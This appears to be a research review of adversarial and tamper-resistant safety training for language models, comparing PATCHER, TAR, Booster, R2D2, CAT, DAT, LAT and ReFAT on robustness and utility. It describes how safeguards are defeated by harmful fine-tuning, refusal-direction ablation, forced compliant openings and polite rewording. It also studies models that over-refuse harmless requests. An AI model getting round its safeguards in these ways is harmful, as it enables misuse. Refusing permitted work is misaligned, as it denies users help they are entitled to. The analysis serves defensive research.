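After the attack, the PATCHER model solved 29.6% of GSM8K's test problems. The attacker's data included 800 GSM8K problems, so this score mainly measures whether the model can still learn a new task, which matters to people who fine-tune open models for honest purposes. PATCHER's developers report that it preserved accuracy on this test and treat this as evidence of utility, but the score doesn't measure the released model's general ability before an attack.

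The paper's MMLU scores have the same limitation, because they were measured after the models had been fine-tuned on a mixture of harmful examples and general instructions. The model trained with PATCHER scored 41.9%, and the one given ordinary safety training scored 35.7%. Either model may have lost or gained ability during safety training, during the fine-tuning attack, or during both, and a single score at the end can't separate these effects.

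LoRA saves compute by training small added matrices instead of all the weights. When fine-tuned this way, the PATCHER model scored only 16.6% or 20.0% on GSM8K, depending on the size of the matrices. The ordinarily trained model scored 16.0% at both sizes, so PATCHER may not be the cause of these low scores. Its developers suggest it could be, because training a model to ignore weight changes may also make it ignore small, useful ones.

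The clearest sign of damage came from raising the loss weight w while keeping the number of attack steps at 300. As w rose from 0.1 to 1, the model became steadily more robust and its GSM8K score after fine-tuning barely changed. At w = 1.0, however, training became unstable and the model sometimes gave incoherent answers. At that setting, the loss applies only to the displaced weights θ + δ and does not directly reward good answers from θ, the weights that the developer will release. Above w = 0.5, the model became much better at giving safe answers with the displaced weights than with θ.

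### From 50 attack steps to 300

The PATCHER paper also varied the number of simulated attack steps, T_train. Protection was weak with 50 steps. Robustness rose quickly between 50 and 300 steps, and further steps brought diminishing gains. The paper measured ASR and the length of δ at each setting, but not general ability.

The sweep doesn't confine the attack to a radius, so taking more steps can also move it farther, and the results can't separate the two effects. FreeLB++ had the same problem. One useful control would be to scale the 50-step displacement to the length of the 300-step one and train against that. If this worked as well as the 300-step attack, distance would explain the gain. Otherwise, the extra steps would matter because they find a more realistic direction.

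The developers explain the gain with a bound on gradient error. Suppose the attacker will take T_test steps. The ideal training gradient would show how a small change to today's weights affects the safe-answer loss after all those steps. PATCHER uses a cheaper gradient, taken at the end of a T_train-step attack with δ held constant. Let σ be the size of the error in that gradient, relative to the size of the ideal one. For a small learning rate η and T_train no larger than T_test,

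$$\sigma\le\eta\big(M_-T_{\text{test}}+M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big)+O(\eta^2).$$

M₋ and M₊ limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful-answer loss and the safe-answer loss change as the weights move. G limits how large the harmful-answer gradient can be compared with the safe-answer gradient. The first term comes from treating δ as a constant. The second comes from stopping the simulated attack too early, and it is the only one that more attack steps reduce.

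With T_test = 2,000, raising T_train from 50 to 300 changes the expression in the large brackets from 2,000M₋ + 1,950M₊G to 2,000M₋ + 1,700M₊G. Even if M₋ were negligible, the expression would fall by only 250/1,950, or just under 13%, whatever the value of G. If M₋ and M₊G were equal, it would fall by about 6%. The exact formula behind the approximation allows a slightly larger fall, but at most 17% while the bound is no higher than 1, the value below which the theory guarantees that a small enough update helps. A change of this size doesn't explain why protection went from weak to strong.

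The bound also doesn't match the experiment, which found diminishing gains. It falls by the same amount for each added step, so going from 300 to 550 steps should help as much as going from 50 to 300. PATCHER's developers suggest that longer simulated attacks drift away from the real one because the two use different data. The bound leaves out this drift because it assumes the data are identical. It also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas PATCHER uses AdamW, an optimiser that rescales every step. The bound gives a reason to expect more attack steps to help, but it doesn't estimate how much.

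The theory fits the experiment somewhat better if we count harmful examples instead of steps. Each step used four examples, so the 2,000-step test attack processed 8,000. About 1,600 of these were harmful, equivalent to 400 steps on harmful data alone. If 400 were the relevant T_test, increasing the number of attack steps in training from 50 to 300 could lower the second term by 71%, and further increases would add little. This adjustment is rough because the mathematics problems also change the weights, but varying the proportion of harmful examples in the test attack could check it.

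### How long an attack stays useful

A second bound covers reuse. If the simulated and real attacks have the same length T, and k is the number of training updates that use one δ, then

$$\sigma\le B_{\eta}+\eta^2M_-M_+Tk+O(\eta^3),$$

where B_η is the error that remains even with a fresh attack. To leading order, B_η is ηM₋T, so reuse adds about ηM₊k times as much error again. That is little as long as ηM₊k is well below 1, and it grows in proportion to k.

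The experiments roughly fit this:

| Updates per attack, k | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.8% | 13.9% | 16.6% |
| 500 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| 1,000 | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

Increasing the number of updates between new attacks (k) from 200 to 500 made little difference, but increasing it from 500 to 1,000 raised the ASR by between 41% and 65%. The main results use k = 1,000, so they don't show PATCHER at its most robust. If total training stayed at 15,000 updates, lowering k to 200 would increase the number of new attacks from 15 to 75 and the total number of attack steps from 4,500 to 22,500. A developer with spare compute might do better to refresh the attack more often than to lengthen each one beyond 300 steps.

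### TAR and its 64-step attacks

TAR, the method of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulates a new attack before every training update. In the main experiments, the developers tried to keep hazardous knowledge out of Llama 3 8B. They first scrambled the model's activations on text about topics such as dangerous biology. They then made 750 training updates, each against a 64-step simulated attack, for a total of 48,000 attack steps. That is more than ten times PATCHER's total, although PATCHER makes 20 times as many training updates.

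The fivefold difference in steps between TAR (64) and PATCHER (300) exaggerates how far apart their simulated attacks are. TAR's learning rate was two to four times as high. Both methods used AdamW for these attacks, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step at most. Over a whole attack, a weight could therefore move about 0.0013 to 0.0026 in TAR and 0.003 in PATCHER. TAR's attack also processed more examples, 4,096 compared with 1,200, because each step used 64.

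In TAR, the choice of loss determined which part of an attack the model learned to block. The first version rewarded the model for raising the attacker's loss. The model learned to make that loss explode in the first few steps, but the attacker soon recovered. A model trained against 64 attack steps can therefore still learn to resist only the first few. The next version rewarded the model for staying as uncertain as possible about the next word of hazardous text, measured every few steps along the attack. This eventually blocked the simulated attacker along the whole path.

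The TAR paper also trained versions with 8, 16, 32 and 64 attack steps and fine-tuned each on hazardous biology for 1,000 steps. With more attack steps in training, the attacker's loss stayed higher and took longer to fall. The paper concludes that more computation in the inner loop increases robustness. PATCHER's sweep also found that more steps helped, but with diminishing gains at larger step counts than TAR tested. Neither sweep reports general ability at each step count.

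TAR's full results do include that loss in general ability. MMLU accuracy on subjects unrelated to the hazardous one fell by an average of 10.6 points across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The developers' extra tests on the biology version help show where the loss comes from. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, on which guessing scores 25%.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | MMLU, other subjects | WMDP biology before attack | WMDP biology after attacks |
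|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Scrambling only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| TAR, attack loss weight 1 | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% |
| TAR, attack loss weight 4 | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The figures after attack are averages over 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. Scrambling alone lowered MMLU by 7.6 points and gave little lasting protection. Adding the simulated attacks with a loss weight of 1 gave most of the protection and left MMLU 2.8 points higher than scrambling alone, possibly because this stage also trains on ordinary data. Raising the weight to 4 lowered MMLU by 7.8 points and lowered the hazardous knowledge score after attack by another 4.7 points. Both TAR versions trained against 64 attack steps, so the step count can't explain these differences between them.

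The developers also tried a version of TAR for refusals, with 100 training updates. After harmful fine-tuning, its average ASR was modestly lower than the original model's (63.9% vs. 72.5%). But its MT-Bench score for chat quality fell from 8.1 to 6.3, and it was more vulnerable to jailbreaks before any fine-tuning, with an ASR of 31.4% compared with 14.7% for the original.

In the PATCHER experiments, TAR did much worse than ordinary safety training, with an AdvBench ASR of 91.2%. This is probably weak evidence about 64-step attacks in general, because the experiments set the attack loss weight to 4.0, the value from TAR's biology experiments, instead of the 0.1 used in its refusal experiments. They also cut the examples per attack step from 64 to 4. For Llama 3 8B, they used the weights released with TAR, which did better than ordinary safety training (80.8% compared with 90.7%).

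### Booster's single step

In *Booster*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that harmful changes to the weights are a probable cause of broken safety training. Their method simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model so that the step makes little progress. In PATCHER's main test, Booster protected the model no better than ordinary safety training on AdvBench (57.4% compared with 56.0%) and did somewhat worse on the other two sets of requests. Simulating one short step apparently gives little information about the effect of 2,000 steps.

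Booster, which trains against a single attack step, was slow to train and scored poorly on general ability in these tests. Training took 3.32 hours, longer than PATCHER, because Booster simulates a new attack for each of its 15,000 updates. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the model scored 14.6% on MMLU, well below the 25% that guessing would give, probably because it failed to answer in the expected form. After LoRA fine-tuning, its GSM8K score was at most half that of the ordinarily trained model in all four settings tested.

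The methods differ in too many ways to attribute these losses to the step count. Booster penalises progress on harmful answers, whereas PATCHER only rewards safe ones. Booster's penalty also has its own weight, which PATCHER's developers chose by a search. The comparison is still evidence against using the number of attack steps alone to measure how harsh training is, because the one-step method appears to have done more damage than the 300-step method.

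### How durable these safeguards are

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined safeguards of this kind in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and cautioned against relying on them too heavily in their current state. They found that just shuffling the attacker's examples could change the result behind the original claim that TAR withstands 1,000 steps of fine-tuning.

TAR's developers confirmed this and traced it to a software fault. A library had replaced their random seeds with its default, so their tests used example orders that had already appeared in training. After they fixed the fault, the model's resistance to nearly all the attacks was consistent for 500 steps but varied between runs at 1,000. Qi and colleagues had also found that the model was vulnerable to attacks through the prompt. The developers attributed this to hazardous text in the data meant to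 preserve ordinary ability, and report that the vulnerability disappeared after they cleaned the data and retrained the model. Their reply supports a narrower claim than their original one, and they add that a determined attacker can eventually bypass any safeguard of this kind.

Attackers can change the learning rate and the training loss as well as the number of steps. *Antidote*, which repairs models after fine-tuning, reports that a large learning rate or many passes through the data easily defeats earlier defences. In PATCHER's own tests, with the attack still at 2,000 steps, a fivefold increase in the attacker's learning rate raised average ASR over the three sets of requests from 20.9% to 64.4% for PATCHER and from 51.1% to 79.9% for ordinary safety training. When the attacker spent half of the steps on a preference loss that favours harmful answers over refusals, PATCHER had almost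 no advantage, averaging 42% to 45% compared with 41% to 47% for ordinary training.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, *TamperBench*, which applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models and searched 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a harder version of MMLU. At least one attack raised each model's harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models included the released weights of TAR and of a model trained with latent adversarial training. They also cite a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best safeguards last for several hundred.

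PATCHER was not among the models in that test. Its developers tried many variations on the attack, but mostly changed one setting at a time. An attacker who searched for the best combination of learning rate, data and loss would probably find a stronger attack than any of those variations, even with the same 2,000 steps.

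## What inspection of over-trained models shows

When training lowers a model's benchmark score, the model may have lost knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge and refuse to use it. The score doesn't distinguish between the two, so researchers have audited finished models with unusual prompts and examined their internal activations.

### The refusal shortcut

R2D2 runs five GCG steps on each attack it draws from its pool. Mazeika and colleagues applied it to Mistral-7B, with 32 harmful requests and 224 ordinary conversations in every batch. The resulting model looked very safe. When Xhonneux and colleagues attacked it with GCG, all 40 attempts failed.

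They then gave the model their 40 harmless requests, worded as commands like the harmful requests in HarmBench. It answered 17 of them (42.5%) and refused even "Tell me a story". Yet it scored 61.7% on MMLU, slightly more than the 60.3% scored by Zephyr-7B, an ordinary chat model from the same family.

The wording of the requests explains much of this. Harmful training examples tend to be blunt commands that start with "Tell me" or "Give instructions". The R2D2 model refused both "Tell me a story" and "Tell me how to build a bomb", but it answered both when they began with "Could you please". It had apparently learned to recognise the style of harmful requests as well as, or instead of, their content.

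This shortcut makes the model less safe as well as less useful. When Xhonneux and colleagues reworded HarmBench's requests politely, the R2D2 model gave harmful answers to 12.5% of them, without any optimised attack. They noticed that their automatic judge sometimes marked harmful answers as safe, so the true share may be higher. A Zephyr model trained with CAT gave no answers that the judge counted as harmful.

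Narrow training data is the most likely cause. Ordinary conversations filled seven-eighths of each R2D2 batch, but if few of them were blunt commands, a blunt command was still a reliable sign of a harmful request. Data can't be the whole explanation, because CAT used the same collections of harmful requests and ordinary chat in the same proportion, and the CAT-trained Zephyr answered almost all the harmless commands. The two methods also differ in their attacks and losses. Comparing their step counts (five for R2D2, ten for CAT) explains little, because a GCG step and an embedding step are very different operations.

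### How the missing chat template hid it

A chat model normally receives each message inside a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. The usual versions of MMLU and ARC present each question without the template, so a model that learned to refuse inside it may not refuse. ARC scoring hides refusals even more, because it compares the probabilities of the listed answers and the model never writes a reply.

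Xhonneux and colleagues restored the template and counted refusals on 5,700 MMLU questions. The R2D2 model refused 308, the CAT-trained Zephyr refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none. CAT, the newer method, therefore also made the model refuse benchmark questions, though somewhat less often than R2D2.

Even with the template, MMLU is an insensitive test of over-refusal. The R2D2 model's 308 refusals are 5.4% of the questions. If it would otherwise have answered 61.7% of those correctly, refusing them would lower its score by only about 3 points, even though it refused more than half of the harmless commands.

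The models also rank differently on the two audits, so a model can pass one test of over-refusal and fail another with different wording. The CAT-trained Zephyr did well on harmless commands and badly on exam questions. The CAT-trained Phi-3-mini refused only 20 exam questions but answered 65% of the harmless commands, down from 97.5% before training.

The number of attack steps doesn't explain these differences. Xhonneux and colleagues used ten steps for every CAT model, but refusals on MMLU ranged from 5 on Gemma-2B to 217 on Zephyr.

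### When the away loss takes over

Over-refusal can also come from the away loss, which has no lower limit. A simplified case with one token per answer shows why the missing limit matters. Let q be the probability of the refusal token and p the probability of the harmful token. Each token has a logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The table gives the size of each loss's slope with respect to its own token's logit, before weighting.

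| Loss | Slope | Early: q = 0.2, p = 0.6 | Late: q = 0.99, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward, −log q | 1 − q | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Plain away, log p | 1 − p | 0.4 | 0.999 |
| Bounded away, −log(1 − p) | p | 0.6 | 0.001 |

Late in training, the model refuses 99% of the time and the toward loss contributes almost no gradient, while the plain away loss contributes a larger gradient than it did at the start. CAT also caps the combined gradient of all the losses, so a large away gradient can reduce the retain loss's effect on each update.

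In preliminary experiments, Xhonneux and colleagues saw the away loss dominate training in this way. Models that had pushed it to an extreme generally stopped answering harmless requests, and the toward loss caused similar problems. They therefore gave both losses a cut-off, beyond which the slope of the loss is reduced to a thousandth of its normal value. The printed formula has the inequality reversed and would weaken each loss before the cut-off, but the intention is clear from their description. With CAT's usual cut-offs of −5 for the away loss and 0.5 for the toward loss, training in the one-token case becomes much weaker once the harmful token's probability is below about 0.7% and the refusal token's is above about 61%.

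They publish no comparison of results with and without cut-offs, so the size of the benefit is unknown. They also tried the bounded loss in the last row of the table, which should solve the problem by itself if the explanation is complete, but they could not find a model that was both robust and useful. Sheshadri and colleagues got far better results with the same form of loss in latent adversarial training, so its effect must depend on the rest of the set-up.

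CAPO relies on its preference target instead of cut-offs. On Phi-3-mini, the model trained with CAPO complied with 90% of the harmless commands and gave 2 refusals on MMLU, compared with 65% and 20 for CAT. This fits the idea that limiting how far the loss pushes the model protects its willingness to answer. But CAPO also used a smaller radius and no ordinary chat data, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

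Later measurements show how far a loss without floors, such as DAT's, can push a model. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) used the released DAT models to score fixed texts as replies to 26 plain harmful requests. They calculated how much training had changed the average log-probability per token, over at most the first 16 tokens of each text. ASD in the table is their own method.

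| Model | Its own usual refusals | Other models' refusals | Generic refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | +4.0 | −32.8 | −45.5 | −105.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASD | +1.0 | +1.6 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, DAT | +2.8 | −6.2 | −9.6 | −23.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, ASD | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.3 |

A change of −105.8 makes a typical token of a harmful answer about 10⁴⁶ times less likely. Safety does not require a reduction that large. Ordinary refusals also became far less likely, although DAT has no loss term meant to suppress them. The missing floors are a plausible cause of these extreme figures, but nobody has tested this by retraining the models with the floors restored.

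The change was much larger on Qwen, where DAT used 40 attack steps, than on Llama, where it used 20. The difference may not be due to the number of steps, because the longer attack could also travel twice as far and the two models differ in many other ways.

### A refusal learned by heart

The only text that DAT made more likely on Qwen was "Sorry, I can't do that.", which CAT uses as its safe answer. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 1,000 replies to each of 100 harmful requests. The original Qwen gave 99,699 distinct replies out of 100,000. The DAT model gave 268, and a single string made up 99.66% of its replies.

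A memorised opening protects a model only when the model writes the opening itself. To test this, the team took harmful answers written by the original Qwen, started the DAT model's response with their first few tokens, and let it continue. With no forced tokens, the DAT model almost always refused. With eight, it never refused directly. It sometimes went on to give the harmful answer, but more often its text became incoherent. Asked for a program that secretly records keystrokes, it continued two lines of code and then repeated the Chinese word for "why".

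A judge that checks only for harm gives that reply a perfect score. A model can therefore have a low attack success rate even though it can no longer write sensibly from certain starting points.

The training objective helps to explain this failure. Let w be the answer so far, and let r(w) be the probability that the finished answer will be a refusal. Then

$$r(w)=\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid w)\,r(w\oplus v),$$

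where π(v | w) is the probability that the next token is v, and w ⊕ v is the answer with that token added. What happens after a compliant opening depends only on the probabilities from that point onwards. Training on a fixed refusal adjusts the probabilities along that refusal. An away loss adds a penalty along one harmful answer, but it only makes the listed next token less likely and doesn't specify a replacement.

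Suppose a model begins with some compliant opening one time in a thousand, and training never covers what follows it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that two models could then have exactly the same training loss even if one always returns to a refusal after that opening and the other never does. When the models write their own openings, their refusal rates would differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. When a user supplies the opening, the first model would always refuse and the second never would. The proof assumes that the probabilities at different points can vary independently, whereas a real network shares its weights between them. It shows that the loss does not determine what a model does after the opening, while the experiment shows what one trained model did there.

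ASD replaces the fixed refusal with feedback on the model's own text. The attacked model writes an answer, including any compliant opening. A frozen copy is given the original request without the attack and computes probabilities for each next token in that answer, and training moves the attacked model's probabilities towards them. On Qwen, the trained model still refused fairly often after eight forced tokens. The advantage did not appear on Llama 3 8B, where the DAT model refused explicitly 16% of the time after eight tokens and the ASD model 6%. Both gave harmful answers 9% of the time.

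Models that did not repeat the memorised sentence also refused too many harmless prompts. The ASD version of Qwen rarely repeated a reply, but it answered only 31% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 50% for the DAT version and 84% for the original. It refused 92% of XSTest's requests for definitions, which the original model always answered. The released LAT version of Llama 3 also over-refuses, and it varies the wording of its refusals. A fixed refusal target probably explains the repetition and some of the broken text, but a model can over-refuse without one.

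### Where refusal sits inside a model

Some researchers have looked at the activations themselves. Their starting point is a finding by Arditi and colleagues from 2024 that refusal in many chat models depends largely on one direction among the activations. To find it, the researcher averages the activations on harmful prompts and subtracts the average on harmless ones. Removing that component from every activation, which researchers call ablation, makes the model much more willing to comply:

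$$h' = h-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h,$$

where h is an activation vector and r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length one.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of Llama 2 7B: the original chat model, one trained against embedding attacks and one trained with LAT at the fourth layer. The paper splits the differences between activations on paired harmful and harmless prompts into independent components, ordered by how much of the variation each explains.

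| Version of Llama 2 7B | First component | Second component | Harmful requests refused after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 5% | 20.4% |
| Embedding attacks | 44% | 5% | 38.1% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

In the LAT model, the first two components held about 74% of the variation, compared with about 54% in the original. The researchers had expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions. The direction from the LAT model was also the most effective for removing refusals from all three versions, so LAT may make refusal easier to locate and switch off. The last column supports this less strongly than it seems to, because the confidence intervals for the original and the LAT model overlap, although the advantage of the embedding-trained version is clear.

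Repetitive refusals may contribute to such concentration. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) linked repeated refusal openings in a small OLMo model to gradients and refusal features that occupy only a few dimensions. Training on more varied openings could spread them out and make refusals harder to ablate. The study covered ordinary refusal training with no attack, so it suggests narrow data as a possible cause. Repetition can't fully explain the LAT result, however, because the LAT version of Llama 3 that Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested used varied refusals.

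For R2D2, the location of refusal seems to change as well. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared R2D2 with ordinary fine-tuning on a model with 7 billion weights. They searched for directions that control refusal without much effect on the model's predictions for safe prompts. They found that under R2D2, the best place to control refusal moved from late layers to early ones. Early layers deal more with the surface of a text, so this shift is consistent with a model that reacts to phrasing, but it doesn't prove that the model does so. Attack success on a fixed set of HarmBench attacks also fell to zero early in training. Later updates couldn't lower it further, so if they reduced the model's utility, they would do so without any safety gain that this test could detect.

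None of this establishes that concentrated or relocated refusal lowers general ability. Abbas and colleagues did not measure utility or vary the number of attack steps.

### What refusal-feature training says about LAT

*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReFAT, a training method based on the refusal direction. The paper first showed that four kinds of jailbreak all shift activations against this direction, and that restoring the lost component makes them largely fail. ReFAT therefore removes the direction from the activations on harmful requests during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. It recalculates the direction every four updates and needs no gradient search, so it has no attack steps in the usual sense.

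Their comparison on Llama 3 8B includes utility. The attack columns show success rates, so lower is better.

| Training of Llama 3 8B | MT-Bench | MMLU | XSTest compliance | GCG | PAIR | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.24 | 65.9% | 97.2% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| Refusal training, no attack | 6.85 | 65.0% | 96.4% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% |
| R2D2 | 6.66 | 64.4% | 90.2% | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% |
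| CAT | 6.94 | 65.0% | 96.6% | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% |
| LAT | 6.54 | 63.8% | 98.0% | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% |
| ReFAT | 6.98 | 65.2% | 97.6% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% |

The LAT model lost the most on both general tests, 0.70 points on MT-Bench and 2.1 on MMLU. The model given refusal training without any attack lost 0.39 and 0.9 points, so fine-tuning alone can explain much of such losses. The difference between the two models does not isolate the effect of the latent attack, because Yu and colleagues trained the other versions themselves but used a LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues had already trained on different data.

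LAT's excellent XSTest score conflicts with other tests of what appears to be the same released model. Hu and colleagues measured 44.4%, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured 52.8%, compared with 80% for the original Llama 3. Differences between the judges probably explain much of the gap. Yu and colleagues averaged the verdicts of three models built to detect harmful answers. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used a judge to detect refusals and separated outright refusals from indirect ones. Of the LAT model's 117 refusals, 115 were indirect, which a harmfulness judge could easily miss.

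R2D2 causes over-refusal even when the more lenient judges score the responses. It lowered compliance by 7 points on Llama 3 and by 12 on Mistral-7B, where refusal training alone lowered it by 4.

### Lost knowledge or unwillingness to answer

In some failures, the model almost certainly still has the knowledge it needs to answer. The ASD version of Qwen called terminating a Python process inappropriate, then gave the commands for doing it. The R2D2 model did not tell a story when asked, but did when the request included the word "please".

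Scores alone can be harder to interpret. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) tested LAT versions of two Llama models as baselines for their own method, which trains on statements about character traits.

| Model | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench (0 to 1) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 46.4% | 78% | 0.632 | 24.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, LAT | 43.8% | 13% | 0.189 | 7.7% |
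| Llama 3 8B, original | 63.0% | 99% | 0.794 | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, LAT | 61.3% | 92% | 0.763 | 45.8% |

On Llama 2, LAT barely changed the exam score, but the model stopped answering most harmless requests, which probably explains why its MT-Bench score collapsed. Its compliance was far below the 96.2% that Sheshadri and colleagues reported for LAT on this model. Le and colleagues list a long system prompt for the LAT baseline that tells the model to avoid harmful content. If they also used it in these tests, it may have made an already cautious model refuse nearly everything.

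For Llama 3, by contrast, refusals seem to explain only a small part of the drop on GSM8K. The LAT version answered 92% of harmless requests. If it refused mathematics problems at a similar rate, refusals would lower its score by about 6 points, but the score fell by almost 30. The rest of the drop could come from worse reasoning, or from answers in a form that the test could not score. MMLU scores would not reflect either problem if the test only compared the probabilities of answer letters.

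A test that separates these explanations has to put the same questions to the original and the trained model in more than one way:

1. Use the chat template, let each model write its answer, and sort the replies into right, wrong, refused and broken.
2. For every question that the trained model refused, keep the template but compare the probabilities of the possible answer letters, so that refusing is no longer an option.

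Suppose the original model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, while the trained model refuses 100 and answers 540 of the other 900 correctly. If the trained model gets 60 of the 100 refused questions right when required to choose a letter, its total is also 600, and it has lost only the willingness to answer. If it gets 25 right, it is guessing, and the knowledge has become inaccessible, at least in that form. If it got only 450 of the 900 attempted questions right instead of 540, refusals couldn't explain that damage.

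The second step uses letter probabilities instead of starting the reply with "The answer is". DAT models often break down after a forced opening, so a failure there would be little evidence of what they know.

Published audits cover parts of this test. Xhonneux and colleagues counted refusals on MMLU but did not report accuracy on the questions the models answered with the template on. Yu and colleagues report in an appendix that ReFAT models refused at most 0.1% of MMLU questions. ReFAT's 0.7-point loss on Llama 3 is therefore too large for refusals to explain, though small enough to be noise.

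### Attack steps or other settings

The best evidence that long training can produce over-refusal comes from the ASD run on Qwen2.5-14B. In each round, Akhondzadeh and colleagues collected new attacks with the same settings, including 250 steps for GCG, and then trained the model on those that succeeded.

| Round | Requests broken by at least one attack | XSTest compliance | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
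| 0 (original) | 100% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| 1 | 90% | 70.0% | 78.7% |
| 2 | not measured | 40.0% | 78.5% |
| 3 | 22% | 25.6% | 78.3% |
| 4 | not measured | 33.6% | 78.2% |
| 5 | 14% | 31.2% | 78.2% |

In a single run, compliance fell by 58 points and MMLU by 0.6 over three rounds. The limits on the attack search stayed fixed, so a higher step count can't have caused these drops. The extra rounds brought more updates and different attacks, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The decline stopped after the third round, while robustness kept improving with further training.

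When the team instead trained Llama 3 on written refusals, compliance was 40.4% after one round and 3.6% after three. By then, no attack worked on the training requests. Robust overfitting in image classifiers also comes from too many updates, but the decline there is in robustness.

No study in this group varied only K. ReFAT shows that a well-chosen perturbation can give good robustness without any search, which is a reason to doubt that many steps are necessary. However, it changes both the perturbation and the step count. The one-step experiment on Gemma-2B remains the closest comparison, but it did not include a test of over-refusal.

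More attack steps could still contribute to over-refusal indirectly. CAT measures its away loss under attack and weakens it once the harmful answer's likelihood falls below the cut-off. A more thorough attack keeps that answer likely for longer, so training has to change the model more before the cut-off takes effect. More steps might therefore cause some of the same over-refusal as a lower cut-off would. One could test this by training with several values of K at a fixed radius and cut-off, then counting refusals with the chat template on.

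## How training intensity is set

A developer who sees over-refusal after adversarial training can't tell from that alone whether the attack took too many steps, the radius was too large, the losses were too strong or the training went on too long. It helps to choose these settings in an order that keeps their effects apart. The procedure below combines practices from several of the experiments described so far:

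1. Decide which attacks the model must withstand and how much utility it may lose.
2. Choose the attack radius and the step size together.
3. Raise the number of attack steps, K, until the attack's loss levels off.
4. Train with that K, save checkpoints along the way, and compare them on robustness and utility.
5. Test the chosen checkpoint with attacks that played no part in the earlier choices.

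### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer wants to protect a chat model from people who can type prompts but can't change its weights. The original model answers 96% of harmless requests that look dangerous and scores 64.0% on MMLU. The developer sets minimum scores of 90% and 63.0% before any adversarial training, because it would be tempting to lower a minimum after seeing a very robust model that falls just below it.

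The attack perturbs embeddings within a set radius, and the developer tries radii of 5% and 10% of the average embedding length. Each step is a fifth of the radius, so five steps can take the attack from the centre to the edge, and further steps search along the edge. If the step size stayed the same while the radius doubled, the attack would need twice as many steps to reach the edge, and the developer might compare an attack that had reached it with one that hadn't. In their LAT experiments, He and colleagues also used steps of a fifth of the radius, with K = 8 steps.

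To choose K, the number of attack steps, the developer runs attacks of different lengths at the 5% radius and records the negative log-probability of the harmful answer, which the attack is meant to lower.

| Attack steps K | Loss on the original model | Loss after a short trial run of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 40 | 1.8 | 4.2 |

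Ten steps look sufficient on the original model. But after some training the model is harder to attack, and going from 10 steps to 20 lowers the loss by 0.5, which makes the harmful answer 1.6 times as likely. Going from 20 to 40 lowers it by only another 0.1, so the developer picks K = 20. A flat loss could also mean that the gradients have become useless, so it is worth checking once that the loss falls to nearly zero without the radius.

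The training runs below all use K = 20. The robustness column gives the share of 200 harmful requests on which a 100-step embedding attack succeeds at the 5% radius.

| Training | Requests broken | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 96% | 64.0% |
| 5% radius, 200 updates | 31% | 94% | 63.8% |
| 5% radius, 400 updates | 15% | 92% | 63.5% |
| 5% radius, 800 updates | 14% | 83% | 63.1% |
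| 10% radius, 400 updates | 8% | 79% | 62.8% |

The checkpoint after 400 updates at the smaller radius is the most robust of those above both minimums. Doubling to 800 updates lowers compliance by nine points and raises robustness by one point. The robustness gain is within the noise, since a rate of 15% on 200 requests has a standard error of 2.5 points. A developer who checked only MMLU would have accepted the 800-update model.

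Finally, the developer tests the model with attacks that had no role in these choices. GCG succeeds on 12% of the requests, PAIR on 18%, and translation into other languages on 41%. More attack steps are unlikely to help with the translations, because the search around each English prompt had already levelled off, but more varied training prompts might. Once the developer has used the translations to change the training, they are no longer an unseen attack, so the next final test needs a different one.

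With fewer requests, noise can exceed the difference being measured. Many published tests use 40 requests, which gives a standard error of 8 percentage points when half the attacks succeed and 3 points when 5% do. Chance also affects training. In *MIXAT* (2025), Dékány, Balauca and colleagues found that randomness mattered most for models with intermediate attack success rates, which are often the models a developer has to choose between.

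### What extra attack steps cost

Xhonneux and colleagues estimate the cost of CAPO by counting passes through the model:

$$\text{passes}=2\,b\,U\,(K+2).$$

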